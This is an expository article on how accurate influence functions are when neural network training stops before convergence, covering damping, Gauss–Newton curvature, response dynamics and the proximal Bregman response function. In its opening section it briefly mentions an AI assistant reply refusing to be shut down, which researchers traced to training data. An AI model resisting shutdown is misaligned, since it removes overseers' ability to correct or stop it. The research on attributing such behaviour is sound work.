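# The accuracy of influence functions when training stops before convergence

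## Influence functions and the assumption that training has converged

An influence function is a formula that estimates how a trained model would change if one of its training examples had counted for slightly less. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s to study how much a single observation affects a fitted model, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to deep learning. Its main attraction is that it needs only the trained model and the training data. The direct way to measure an example's effect is to retrain the model without it, which takes too much computation to repeat for every example behind a large model. Researchers use influence functions to find mislabelled data, debug models and trace a behaviour to the training examples behind it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model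 Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. Among other things, they looked for the training passages behind a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down.

The derivation of the influence function formula assumes that the model is at a minimum of its training loss, but most neural networks never reach one. In their own test case, Koh and Liang trained a small convolutional network (2,616 parameters) on a tenth of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, for 500,000 steps. The training loss was then 0.14, and another 500,000 steps lowered it to 0.12, so the network had not converged at step 500,000. If the network misreads a digit at that point, the formula still gives every training image a score meant to measure its contribution to the error. It is not obvious how those scores relate to the network as it stands,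 or to the one that longer training would have produced.

### Loss, curvature and gradient flow

Take N training examples and a model with parameters θ. The loss of one example, ℓₖ(θ), measures how badly the model does on example k. The training loss is the average over all examples,

L(θ) = (1/N) Σₙ ℓₙ(θ),

including any penalty on large parameters. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector of first derivatives of L, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. The Hessian H(θ) = ∇²L(θ) is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature along that direction: positive where the loss curves upward like a valley, zero where it has no curvature, negative where it curves downward like a ridge.

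A stationary point is a parameter setting where the gradient is zero. A local minimum is a stationary point with no lower loss nearby, and the Hessian there has no negative eigenvalues. A saddle point is also stationary, but the loss decreases in some directions from it.

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters by −η∇L(θ), where η is the learning rate. When the steps are small, the parameters closely follow a smooth curve called gradient flow, which solves

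dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

In this equation, t is flow time, the sum of the learning rates over the steps taken so far. A thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.01 give a flow time of 10. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a noisy version of the same flow.

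Gradient flow approaches a minimum without reaching it in finite time. Near a minimum, the remaining distance along a direction of curvature h shrinks in proportion to e^(−ht), where t is the flow time. At t = 10, a direction with curvature 1 has less than 0.005% of its distance left, while a direction with curvature 0.01 still has 90% left. A network that has nearly converged in high-curvature directions can therefore still have most of the distance left to cover in low-curvature ones.

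### Deriving the formula

Reduce the weight of example k in the training loss from 1/N to 1/N − ε. The downweighted loss is L(θ) − εℓₖ(θ). At ε = 0 it is the ordinary training loss, and at ε = 1/N the example has gone. Write θ(ε) for the minimum of the downweighted loss and θ⋆ = θ(0) for the minimum of L. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every small ε

∇L(θ(ε)) − ε∇ℓₖ(θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε gives

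H(θ(ε)) θ′(ε) − ∇ℓₖ(θ(ε)) − ε∇²ℓₖ(θ(ε)) θ′(ε) = 0.

At ε = 0 the last term on the left vanishes. What remains is H(θ⋆) θ′(0) = ∇ℓₖ(θ⋆), and solving for θ′(0) yields the influence function:

r⋆ = H(θ⋆)⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θ⋆).

The derivation assumes convergence because it differentiates the condition that the gradient equals zero. At ε = 0, that condition is ∇L(θ⋆) = 0. At a checkpoint θ_T, the parameters saved when a run stops early, ∇L(θ_T) is nonzero, so there is no valid equation to differentiate. Koh and Liang instead derive the formula by a Taylor expansion, where the same assumption lets them set the standalone gradient of the training loss to zero.

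Nothing stops anyone from evaluating the final formula at θ_T anyway. The result, H(θ_T)⁻¹∇ℓₖ(θ_T), is the checkpoint estimate, and computing it is standard practice. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, state openly that they take gradients and curvature at the final parameters because the model may not have fully converged. (Unrolled differentiation, which differentiates through every recorded training step, avoids the assumption at a higher cost.)

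The derivation also needs the Hessian to be invertible, so that the implicit function theorem guarantees that θ(ε) exists and varies smoothly with ε. Koh and Liang make the stronger assumption that the loss is strictly convex, which means it has at most one minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call it a misconception that influence functions require convexity. The derivation supports them, because it needs only a local minimum with an invertible Hessian, and the formula then describes how that minimum shifts, even if the loss has many others. A leftover gradient is a more basic problem, because the derivation starts by assuming that the gradient is zero.

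Signs and scales differ between papers. From here on, a positive ε reduces the weight of the example, as in Mlodozeniec and colleagues and in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022). Koh and Liang increase the weight, so their formula has a minus sign. Wang and colleagues reduce the weight in units of 1/N, so their derivative has a factor of 1/N and ε = 1 removes the example completely.

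### From parameters to a test loss

Few people care about the parameters for their own sake. Let m(θ) be the quantity of interest, usually the loss on one test example. By the chain rule, removing example k changes it by approximately

(1/N) ∇m(θ⋆)ᵀ H(θ⋆)⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θ⋆).

A positive value means the test loss would rise without the example, so the example helped. For the misread digit, one would compute this score for every training image and look at the most negative ones. The hardest part to compute, H⁻¹∇m, is the same for all training images. Each image then requires one gradient and one dot product.

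For example, suppose we fit a single number θ to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, with ℓₙ(θ) = ½(θ − xₙ)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, 4, and its Hessian is 1. The gradient of the last example's loss is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing that example shifts θ by −6/4 = −1.5. The true shift is −2, since the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The prediction has the right sign but is too small, because the formula extrapolates linearly from an infinitesimal change to a full removal. This error is unrelated to early stopping, and it becomes negligible with thousands of examples, since the true shift in this model is N/(N − 1) times the predicted one.

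### Damping and the Gauss–Newton matrix

Multiplying a gradient by the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, divides its component along each eigenvector of H by the corresponding eigenvalue, which is the curvature in that direction. A curvature of 0.001 magnifies the component a thousandfold, and a negative curvature reverses its sign. If any curvature is zero, H⁻¹ does not exist and the formula is undefined.

The Hessian cannot have negative eigenvalues at a minimum, but it can when training stops before reaching one. The Hessian of Koh and Liang's unconverged network was not positive definite, meaning that its eigenvalues were not all positive. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021) describes the usual end point of training as having mostly flat or nearly flat directions and a few with negative curvature. The paper also states that only a positive-definite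 matrix has an inverse, which is too strict. Negative eigenvalues do not prevent inversion, but they make the influence estimate wrong.

Consider a model with one parameter and output θ², trained on a single target of 1 with loss ½(θ² − 1)². The Hessian is the second derivative, 6θ² − 2. If training stops at θ = 0.5 on its way up to the minimum at 1, the Hessian is −0.5 and the gradient is −0.75, so the gradient divided by the Hessian is +1.5. The formula therefore predicts that giving the example less weight would move θ up toward 1, which is the wrong direction because training on the example also moves θ toward 1.

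The usual fix is damping, which replaces H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. This raises every eigenvalue by λ, so λ must exceed the magnitude of the most negative one. Koh and Liang used λ = 0.01 for their unconverged network. Bae and colleagues show that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ_T‖² to the loss, which penalizes the parameters for moving away from their current values. With λ = 0.01, the multiplier for a direction of curvature 1 falls only from 1 to 0.99, while the multiplier for a curvature of 0.001 falls from 1,000 to 91. Training is also furthest from finished in the low-curvature directions, so damping and early stopping both disturb the same part of the estimate.

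Most recent work also swaps the Hessian for the Gauss–Newton matrix. The loss depends on the parameters through the model's outputs, and the chain rule splits the Hessian into two parts accordingly. The first part is

G = (1/N) Σₙ Jₙᵀ Bₙ Jₙ,

where Jₙ holds the derivatives of the outputs on example n with respect to the parameters, and Bₙ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. The second part is the curvature of the outputs themselves, weighted by how strongly the loss still pulls on each output. For squared error that weight is the residual, the prediction minus the target. The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps G and drops the second part, which is the part that can turn negative.

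G has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy (the standard loss for classification) are. For these losses, G equals the Fisher information matrix, as *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) notes. G can still have zero eigenvalues, so practitioners damp it too, using G + λI, which is invertible for any positive λ.

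In the one-parameter example, G is 4θ², which equals 1 at θ = 0.5. The estimate becomes −0.75, which now has the right direction, because θ would have climbed more slowly with less weight on the example. At the minimum, θ = 1, the residual is zero, and G and H are both 4. In general, G and H differ more when residuals are large, as they tend to be early in training, so the substitution tends to change the formula most at early checkpoints, where it is most needed.

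### Why training stops early

Bae and colleagues give two reasons for stopping before the optimum: limited computing resources and the wish to avoid overfitting. A model overfits when its training loss keeps falling while its loss on fresh data starts to rise. A developer who sees this keeps the checkpoint from before the rise and does not want to reach the minimum of the training loss.

The computing budget usually determines when a language model stops training. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) write in *Under the Influence* that neural models are rarely trained to convergence, and their larger models follow a "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio of parameters to training text. That ratio is chosen to minimize loss for a fixed amount of computation, regardless of whether the gradient has vanished by the end of training.

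Learning-rate schedules can also stop training before it converges, and this is harder to notice. Many schedules shrink the learning rate toward zero by the last step, so the parameters stop moving even if the gradient is still large. A flat loss curve at the end of such a run is therefore poor evidence of a stationary point. The convergence theorem of Mlodozeniec and colleagues requires learning rates whose sum over all steps is infinite, a condition no finite run can strictly meet.

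Training can be much too short to converge. One of the paper's networks, which predicts the strength of concrete, trains for 580 steps at a learning rate of at most 0.03, which gives a flow time of at most 17.4. Its optimiser also uses momentum, which carries each gradient over into later steps and increases the effective time about tenfold. Even so, the parameters would cover only about 16% of the distance to the minimum along a direction with curvature 0.001.

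### Measuring accuracy

The direct way to check an influence estimate is leave-one-out retraining, which involves training one model on all the data and another without example k, then comparing them on the quantity of interest. The second run can start from the original random initialisation or continue from the checkpoint. Koh and Liang continued from the checkpoint of their unconverged network for 30,000 more steps.

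Bae and colleagues point out that when training continues from an unconverged checkpoint with an example removed, much of the change comes from the extra training and would have happened with the example still in place. They propose comparing influence estimates with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) instead. The PBRF is the solution of a modified training problem for which the checkpoint is already optimal.

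Retraining from scratch introduces randomness because the initialisation and the order of the batches both affect the final model. Two runs on identical data can therefore differ by more than the effect of one example among thousands. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that a poor match with a single retraining run may reflect this noise more than a bad estimate, and they compare averages over many runs. Another remedy is to remove a large random subset of the data at a time, which makes the effect larger relative to the noise, and to test whether the estimates rank the subsets correctly. The linear datamodelling score (LDS), a common benchmark, works this way.

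Both kinds of test usually report a rank correlation. Spearman's version replaces the predicted and the actual changes by their ranks and computes the ordinary correlation between the ranks. For n items without ties it equals

1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Identical orderings score 1, reversed orderings score −1, and unrelated orderings score about 0. If four examples have predicted ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and actual ranks 1, 3, 2, 4, the score is 0.8.

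Rank correlation suits someone who wants to find the most influential examples, but it ignores scale. An estimate ten times too large for every example still scores a perfect 1. If stopping early shrank or inflated all influences by a common factor, the rank correlation would not change, but the distance between the estimated and the true parameter change would.

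## Three quantities compared at a stopped checkpoint

If a training run stops before it converges, "the influence of example k" can mean three different things. Each is a vector that describes how the parameters change when example k counts for less:

- The checkpoint estimate is the influence formula evaluated where training stopped, H(θ_T)⁻¹∇ℓₖ(θ_T).
- The converged influence is the same formula evaluated at the minimum that further training would reach, H(θ⋆)⁻¹∇ℓₖ(θ⋆).
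- The response, r(T), is the derivative of the stopped run's own parameters with respect to ε, the amount of weight that example k loses.

Suppose a developer stops training a digit classifier after 500,000 steps and suspects that one training image has the wrong label. The response predicts how the classifier would have turned out after the same 500,000 steps with less weight on that image. The converged influence is the relevant quantity if the developer plans to keep training until the loss reaches its minimum. Someone who has the finished classifier but no record of its training can use the checkpoint estimate as one measure of how sensitive the classifier is to the image.

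The location gap is the checkpoint estimate minus the converged influence, which use the same formula at different parameters. The time gap is the converged influence minus the response, and it reflects training that never took place. The total gap is the checkpoint estimate minus the response, which equals the location gap plus the time gap. The location and time gaps can partly cancel, so a small total gap is not proof that the checkpoint is near a minimum.

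Bae and colleagues also call a difference a "gap" rather than an "error" when it arises because two quantities measure different things. Their "non-convergence gap" is a separate comparison between retraining from the checkpoint on the original loss and retraining on the modified loss that defines the PBRF.

### The response equation

Imagine two runs of gradient flow that start from the same parameters. One follows the ordinary training loss L and the other follows the downweighted loss L − εℓₖ. The parameters of the downweighted run, θ(t, ε), obey

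∂θ/∂t = −∇L(θ) + ε∇ℓₖ(θ).

Write r for ∂θ/∂ε. Differentiating both sides with respect to ε, and swapping the order of the two derivatives on the left, gives

∂r/∂t = −H(θ) r + ∇ℓₖ(θ) + ε∇²ℓₖ(θ) r.

At ε = 0 the last term vanishes, which leaves the response equation:

dr/dt = −H(θ(t)) r + ∇ℓₖ(θ(t)), with r(0) = 0.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues use this equation in the proof of their convergence theorem. The derivation does not require the gradient of L to be zero, so the equation holds throughout training.

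The term ∇ℓₖ(θ(t)) is the direct effect of the lower weight. Training on example k moves the parameters along −∇ℓₖ, so lowering its weight makes them move less in that direction. This shifts the lower-weight run along +∇ℓₖ relative to the other run. In stochastic gradient descent, the direct effect occurs only at steps whose batch contains the example.

The term −H(θ(t)) r describes how the rest of training changes an existing separation between the two runs. The separation shrinks at rate h along a direction of positive curvature h, because both runs descend into the same valley. It persists along directions of zero curvature and grows along directions of negative curvature.

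The starting value is zero because both runs share an initialization. For a fine-tuned model, that initialization could be the pretrained model, and r(T) would then cover only the example's effect during fine-tuning.

If the parameters are at a minimum and r has stopped changing, the equation reduces to Hr = ∇ℓₖ. The converged influence is therefore the steady-state value of the response, which a long run approaches under suitable conditions. The response of a stopped run may be far from that value. It also depends on the curvature and gradients along the whole training path, whereas the checkpoint estimate depends only on the end point.

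### A quadratic loss stopped at flow time 10

Take a model with two parameters and training loss

L(θ) = ½(θ₁² + 0.01θ₂²).

The curvature is 1 along θ₁ and 0.01 along θ₂. Suppose the loss of example k has a constant gradient g along both. Neither the Hessian nor the example's gradient then varies with location, so the influence formula gives g/1 = g along θ₁ and g/0.01 = 100g along θ₂ at both the checkpoint and the minimum. The location gap is zero, even though 90% of the distance along θ₂ remains at flow time 10.

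Along a direction of curvature h, the response equation becomes dr/dt = −hr + g. Starting from zero, its solution is

r(T) = g(1 − e^(−hT))/h.

At T = 10 this is 1.00g for curvature 1 and 9.52g for curvature 0.01. For curvature 0.01, the checkpoint estimate of 100g therefore exactly matches the converged influence but is about ten times too large for the stopped run.

This is because influence takes time to build up. Along θ₂ the two runs separate at a rate of g per unit of flow time, and very little curvature pulls them back together. After 10 units the separation is about 9.52g. It would reach 90g, or 90% of its final value, only at a flow time of about 230. Ordinary gradient descent gives almost the same result, with a separation of 9.52g after 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

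*Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) has a discrete version of this time gap. It approximates a damped influence function by simulating T update steps, and the result differs from that function by a term proportional to (I − ηH)ᵀH⁻¹, where the superscript T is the number of steps and H includes the damping. The paper treats this difference as an estimation error, which is reasonable because its target is the influence function. If the target is instead the response of a run with T steps, the difference is part of the quantity being estimated.

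A time gap can also change the ranking of examples. In the quadratic model, suppose example A has gradient 20 along θ₁ only, example B has gradient 1 along θ₂ only, and the test loss is equally sensitive to both parameters. The influence formula gives A a score of 20 and B a score of 100, but the responses at flow time 10 are 20 for A and 9.52 for B. This reverses the order, which a rank correlation would detect.

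Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, found a similar effect in a controlled experiment. They trained a logistic regression classifier on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, with a penalty that gives the loss a single minimum. From that minimum, they compared how different training procedures respond to a change in one example. Ranking the examples by their five-step responses gave much the same order as ranking them by their one-step responses, but the inverse-Hessian ranking was almost uncorrelated with the one-step ranking. Since the model had converged, the disagreement cannot be explained by a checkpoint away from the minimum. They call this a mismatch of specification, not an error in approximating a fixed quantity.

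The quadratic model has no location gap, so the three quantities cannot all differ from one another. They do differ in the one-parameter model with output θ² and target 1. At θ = 0.5, its checkpoint estimate is +1.5, while its converged influence is 0 because the model fits its only example perfectly at the minimum. With a single example, reducing the weight only slows training, so the response is the flow time T multiplied by the current gradient, or −0.75T. A run that starts at θ = 0.1 reaches 0.5 at a flow time of about 0.87, so its response is −0.66. A run that starts at 0.01 takes 2.03, so its response is −1.52. Both runs stop at the same checkpoint and therefore have the same checkpoint estimate, which has the wrong sign for both.

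### Damping as a stand-in for early stopping

Early stopping keeps the response small along low-curvature directions, and damping shrinks the influence estimate along the same directions. In the quadratic model, the damped estimate g/(h + λ) nearly equals the response if the damping λ is 1/T. At flow time T = 10, λ is 0.1. The damped estimate is then 0.91g for curvature h = 1, where the response is 1.00g, and 9.09g for h = 0.01, where the response is 9.52g.

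Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, arrive at this rule from the training run. They treat the average curvature and gradient as constant over K steps at learning rate η, which gives the factor (1 − e^(−ηKh))/h. They point out that 1/(h + λ) behaves similarly if λ = 1/(ηK). Since ηK is the flow time T, this is the 1/T rule, and it gives a formula for λ, which practitioners otherwise tune by hand.

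The rule works because stopping early is known to act much like L2 regularization, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. When H and g are constant, the response equation reads dr/dt = −(Hr − g). This is itself gradient flow, starting from zero, on the quadratic

q(r) = ½ rᵀHr − gᵀr.

q has its minimum at H⁻¹g, the converged influence. The response r(T) is the point gradient flow on q reaches by time T. Adding the L2 penalty (λ/2)‖r‖² to q moves its minimum to (H + λI)⁻¹g, which is the damped estimate. Comparing the response with the damped estimate is therefore the same as comparing early stopping with L2 regularization on the same problem.

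Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) made that comparison for linear regression in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*. Along a direction of curvature h, stopping at time t keeps a fraction 1 − e^(−ht) of the full solution, and an L2 penalty keeps h/(h + λ). Setting λ = 1/t keeps these fractions close, though no single λ makes them equal at every curvature. Ali and colleagues proved that, with λ = 1/t, the expected squared error of the early-stopped coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of the L2-regularized ones.

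Their inequalities also bound the error of the damped estimate in the quadratic model. The response is never smaller than the damped estimate and never more than 1.30 times as large. The worst case is where hT is about 1.8, which at flow time 10 means a curvature of 0.18:

| Quantity at flow time 10 | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.18 | Curvature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 1.00g | 4.64g | 9.52g |
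| Estimate without damping | 1.00g | 5.56g | 100g |
| Estimate with damping 0.1 | 0.91g | 3.57g | 9.09g |
| Estimate with damping 0.01 | 0.99g | 5.26g | 50g |

An exact match would need a different amount of damping in each direction. Ali and colleagues derive the penalty that reproduces early stopping exactly, and its strength in a direction with curvature h is h/(e^(hT) − 1). In the quadratic model, that is about 0.095 for curvature 0.01 and 0.00005 for curvature 1. Early stopping hardly affects the high-curvature direction, whereas uniform damping reduces the estimate there by 9%.

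The bottom row of the table uses Koh and Liang's damping of 0.01, which they did not choose to match the length of a run. By the 1/T rule, this damping corresponds to a flow time of 100. For a run that stopped at 10, the resulting estimate along the low-curvature direction is about five times too large. Choosing a damping value also sets, perhaps unintentionally, roughly how long a run the estimate describes.

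Sindlinger and colleagues warn that the standard fixes for an ill-behaved Hessian shift the estimate away from the effect of leave-one-out retraining. In the quadratic model this shift can help, because damping near 1/T brings the estimate closer to the result of retraining for the same length of time.

The 1.30 bound depends on the curvature being constant and nonnegative. With curvature −0.1 at flow time 10, the response is about 17g, but damping of 0.1 makes the denominator zero, so the estimate is undefined. The Gauss–Newton matrix avoids this failure by removing negative curvature, but the estimate then misses the growth in the response that negative curvature causes. If the curvature changes substantially during training, a single damping value can at best roughly approximate the effect of the whole path.

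### Which quantity do users want?

Sindlinger and colleagues list debugging, data curation, and credit and compensation for rights holders among the uses of data attribution. Most of these uses concern a model whose training was actually stopped at some point, which is a reason to prefer the response. A rights holder who asks how much a book contributed to a language model is asking about that model and its training budget. In the quadratic model, about 90% of the converged influence along θ₂ would come from training that never happened, and compensating anyone for that part would be hard to justify. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the response of a training run directly and names unlearning (removing the effect of chosen data from a trained model) and debugging as applications.

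There is also a statistical argument for the response. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) treats the training trajectory as part of the estimator when training stops early, because the stopping time sets how strongly the model is regularized. On that view, a measure of influence that ignores the stopping time applies to a different estimator.

The response's main drawback is that it can be specific to a single run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then computed responses over short windows of training. In four windows of 100 steps, the scores accurately ranked the effects of removing data and retraining from the same checkpoint, with a median LDS of at least 0.86. But when they scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the rank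 correlations between runs were only −0.01 to 0.09.

This matters more for deciding which data to buy for the next model than for debugging a particular one. Patterns across whole types of data did carry over between Lee and colleagues' runs. Worked examples and basic arithmetic facts were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. A curator could probably use that finding, but not the ranking of individual blocks.

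The converged influence has the advantage of not depending on when training stopped. If the loss has a single minimum, this influence does not depend on the initialization or the learning rate either, only on the data and the model class. It suits a developer who will continue training, or a statistician who treats the minimum as the real estimate and the checkpoint as an approximation of it. There is much less reason to use it for a network that a developer stopped early to avoid overfitting.

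A practical advantage of the checkpoint estimate is that it requires no training history. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between access to the training algorithm, access to the intermediate checkpoints, and access to only the final model. Someone who downloads a model from a public platform usually has only the final model, and so cannot measure what an example contributed during training. The paper proposes measuring the model's sensitivity to the example instead, with further training as the standard of comparison.

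Bae and colleagues (2022) defend the checkpoint estimate even when training could continue. They regard the effect of longer training as a nuisance and argue that tasks such as finding mislabelled data rarely need an exact match with retraining. This argument is good against the converged influence but weaker against the response, which compares two runs of equal length and so involves no extra training.

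Grosse and colleagues wanted to know how a language model's behaviour would change if a given sequence were added to its training set. This question is about the training run, so the response matches it best. They acknowledge that the influence function, a substitute that takes less compute, is more local to the trained parameters than their original question. They expect it to miss some of what happens during training, such as the formation of complex circuits inside the network.

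## What the influence formula computes at an unconverged checkpoint

The usual derivation of the influence function fails at an unconverged checkpoint because the gradient there is not zero. However, the formula still gives the exact derivative of the solution to a modified problem, one changed so that the checkpoint is already a solution.

Suppose we again fit a single number θ to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 with squared error, starting from θ = 0, but stop at θ = 3 on the way to the minimum at 4. The Hessian is 1 everywhere. For the data point 10, the checkpoint estimate is 3 − 10 = −7, the converged influence is 4 − 10 = −6, and the response of the stopped run is about −5.9.

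### Keeping the leftover gradient fixed

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, drop the requirement that the gradient be zero and require only that it stay the same. Their Theorem 1 applies at any parameters θ_T where the gradient is continuously differentiable and the Hessian is nonsingular, meaning that none of its eigenvalues is zero. For every small enough ε, there is then exactly one point Θ(ε) near θ_T where the downweighted loss has the gradient that the ordinary loss has at θ_T:

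∇L(Θ(ε)) − ε∇ℓₖ(Θ(ε)) = ∇L(θ_T).

The right-hand side does not depend on ε. Differentiating at ε = 0 therefore gives H(θ_T)Θ′(0) − ∇ℓₖ(θ_T) = 0, so

Θ′(0) = H(θ_T)⁻¹∇ℓₖ(θ_T).

This is exactly the checkpoint estimate, and the derivation does not assume convexity. If θ_T is stationary, the right-hand side of the condition is zero. Θ(ε) is then a stationary point of the downweighted loss, and the result is the classical influence function.

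Equivalently, Θ(ε) is a stationary point of L(θ) − ∇L(θ_T)ᵀθ − εℓₖ(θ). The linear term cancels the gradient of L at the checkpoint θ_T, so the checkpoint estimate is an ordinary influence function for the modified loss L(θ) − ∇L(θ_T)ᵀθ.

This explains the wrong sign in the earlier model with output θ² and target 1. At θ = 0.5 the curvature is −0.5, so the checkpoint is a local maximum of the tilted loss. The estimate of +1.5 correctly describes how that maximum moves, but gradient descent moves away from maxima, so the maximum's movement is a poor guide to training. The theorem also holds only for small changes. In this model, once the example has lost about 2.6% of its weight, the loss is not steep enough anywhere between 0 and 1 to match the original gradient, so the nearby point no longer exists.

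Even at a true stationary point, as Schioppa and colleagues stress, nothing guarantees that retraining on the downweighted loss would end at Θ(ε), because the formula ignores the path of training. (They also show that the two runs can move further apart as training continues.)

If the Hessian is singular, they hold the parameters fixed along the directions of zero curvature and apply the theorem to the rest. In practice, this means keeping only the directions with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value. Damping would be a poor substitute in their ResNet image classifier. The most negative eigenvalue was about −5, so the damping would have to exceed 5, whereas they used regularization of around 0.0001. With damping of 6, directions of curvature 1 and 0.001 would get multipliers of 0.14 and 0.17 instead of 1 and 1,000, which removes most of the information in the inverse Hessian.

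### The term that the formula leaves out

Koh and Liang had a looser interpretation. They approximated the loss around the checkpoint by a quadratic and related the formula to a Newton step, which jumps directly to the stationary point of that quadratic. On the full data, the Newton step is Δ = −H(θ_T)⁻¹∇L(θ_T). Wei and colleagues calculate how this step changes when example k loses weight. Without damping, the derivative is

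H(θ_T)⁻¹(∇ℓₖ(θ_T) + ∇²ℓₖ(θ_T)Δ).

At a stationary point, Δ is zero and the full expression reduces to the familiar formula. At other points, the familiar formula omits the second term. In the data-fitting example, Δ is +1 and the second derivative of the example's loss is 1, so the full expression gives −7 + 1 = −6, which is the converged influence. The omitted term accounts for the whole location gap here because the loss is quadratic and one Newton step reaches its minimum.

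Existing methods generally leave this term out. Wei and colleagues also omit it in their experiments, but they derive a way to include it near a minimum that takes less computation: evaluating the example's gradient at θ_T + Δ instead of at θ_T. That would be a fairly small change to current practice, but it requires a good estimate of Δ, which is hard to obtain when the Hessian is nearly singular.

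### The proximal Bregman response function

The tilted loss makes the checkpoint stationary but not necessarily a minimum. Bae and colleagues construct a training problem for which it is always a minimum. Write fₙ(θ) for the model's output on example n, and cₙ(y) for the loss on that example as a function of the output y, so that ℓₙ(θ) = cₙ(fₙ(θ)). The PBRF is the value of θ that minimizes

(1/N) Σₙ Dₙ(fₙ(θ), fₙ(θ_T)) − εℓₖ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_T‖².

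The first term penalizes changes to the checkpoint's predictions. Dₙ is a Bregman divergence, the height of a convex function above its tangent line:

Dₙ(y, y_T) = cₙ(y) − cₙ(y_T) − ∇cₙ(y_T)ᵀ(y − y_T),

where y_T is the checkpoint's output. For squared error this is ½(y − y_T)², so the original target drops out. Bae and colleagues point out that, for squared error and cross-entropy, the term amounts to training on the same inputs with the checkpoint's own predictions as labels. In the data-fitting example, the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 become 3, 3, 3 and 3.

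The second term, −εℓₖ(θ), rewards a higher loss on example k, so it represents partially removing that example. The third, the proximity term, is the same penalty on parameter changes that damping adds.

At ε = 0, the checkpoint θ_T is the unique minimizer of the objective, however early training stopped. Every Dₙ is at least zero because a convex function never falls below its tangent, and Dₙ equals zero when the output is unchanged. The proximity term is zero at θ_T and positive everywhere else, so the whole objective is zero at the checkpoint and positive at any other parameters.

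Because the checkpoint is a minimum, the implicit function theorem applies, and it requires the second derivatives of the objective at θ_T. As with the ordinary loss, the chain rule splits these into a Gauss–Newton part and a part containing the curvature of the outputs. The weight on the output curvature is now the slope of Dₙ, which is zero at the checkpoint. That part disappears, and the derivative of the PBRF with respect to ε is

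(G(θ_T) + λI)⁻¹∇ℓₖ(θ_T).

Grosse and colleagues give this result for nonlinear networks, with the opposite sign because they add weight to the example. Bae and colleagues derive a version with the ordinary Hessian, but it requires outputs that are linear in the parameters, in which case G and H are equal. For a neural network, then, the damped Gauss–Newton estimate is the exact derivative of the PBRF, while an estimate with the ordinary Hessian only approximates it. *Steering by Influence* (2026) also describes the Gauss–Newton version as an exact influence for a different object.

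With linear outputs and no damping, the PBRF coincides with the point Θ(ε) of Schioppa and colleagues, because subtracting the tangent in output space then changes the loss in the same way as subtracting it in parameter space. For nonlinear models, the two can move in opposite directions. In the model with output θ², stopped at 0.5, Θ(ε) moves at a rate of +1.5 and the undamped PBRF at −0.75.

### Five differences between retraining and the formula

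Basu and colleagues had argued in 2020 that influence functions are fragile in deep learning, because they often fail to predict the effect of retraining. Bae and colleagues use the PBRF to find out where the mismatch comes from. They start from leave-one-out retraining and change one thing at a time until they arrive at the influence estimate:

- **Warm-start gap:** retraining starts from the checkpoint instead of the original initialization. If the loss has many minima, the two runs can end in different places.
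- **Proximity gap:** the retraining loss gains the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ_T‖².
- **Non-convergence gap:** the Bregman divergence to the checkpoint's predictions replaces the training loss. The solution is now the PBRF.
- **Linearization error:** a linear approximation replaces the network's outputs, and a quadratic one replaces the loss. The solution is now exactly the damped Gauss–Newton estimate.
- **Solver error:** an iterative algorithm approximates the inverse matrix, which is too large to compute directly. In these experiments the algorithm was LiSSA, which builds up the answer from repeated matrix-vector products.

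The sum of these distances is an upper bound on the distance between the two ends of the chain. The individual distances are not percentages of that end-to-end distance, because changes in opposite directions can cancel.

For each model, Bae and colleagues trained a base network and then repeated the procedure 20 times, each time deleting a different random training example. The variants that started from the checkpoint trained for half as many epochs (passes through the data) as the base network. The models ranged from logistic regression to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, simple fully connected networks), an eight-layer autoencoder, four convolutional image classifiers and a two-layer Transformer trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. The table gives the average distance between the networks' outputs on the training data for a selection of these:

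| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearization error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MLP, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| VGG13, MNIST | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
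| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |
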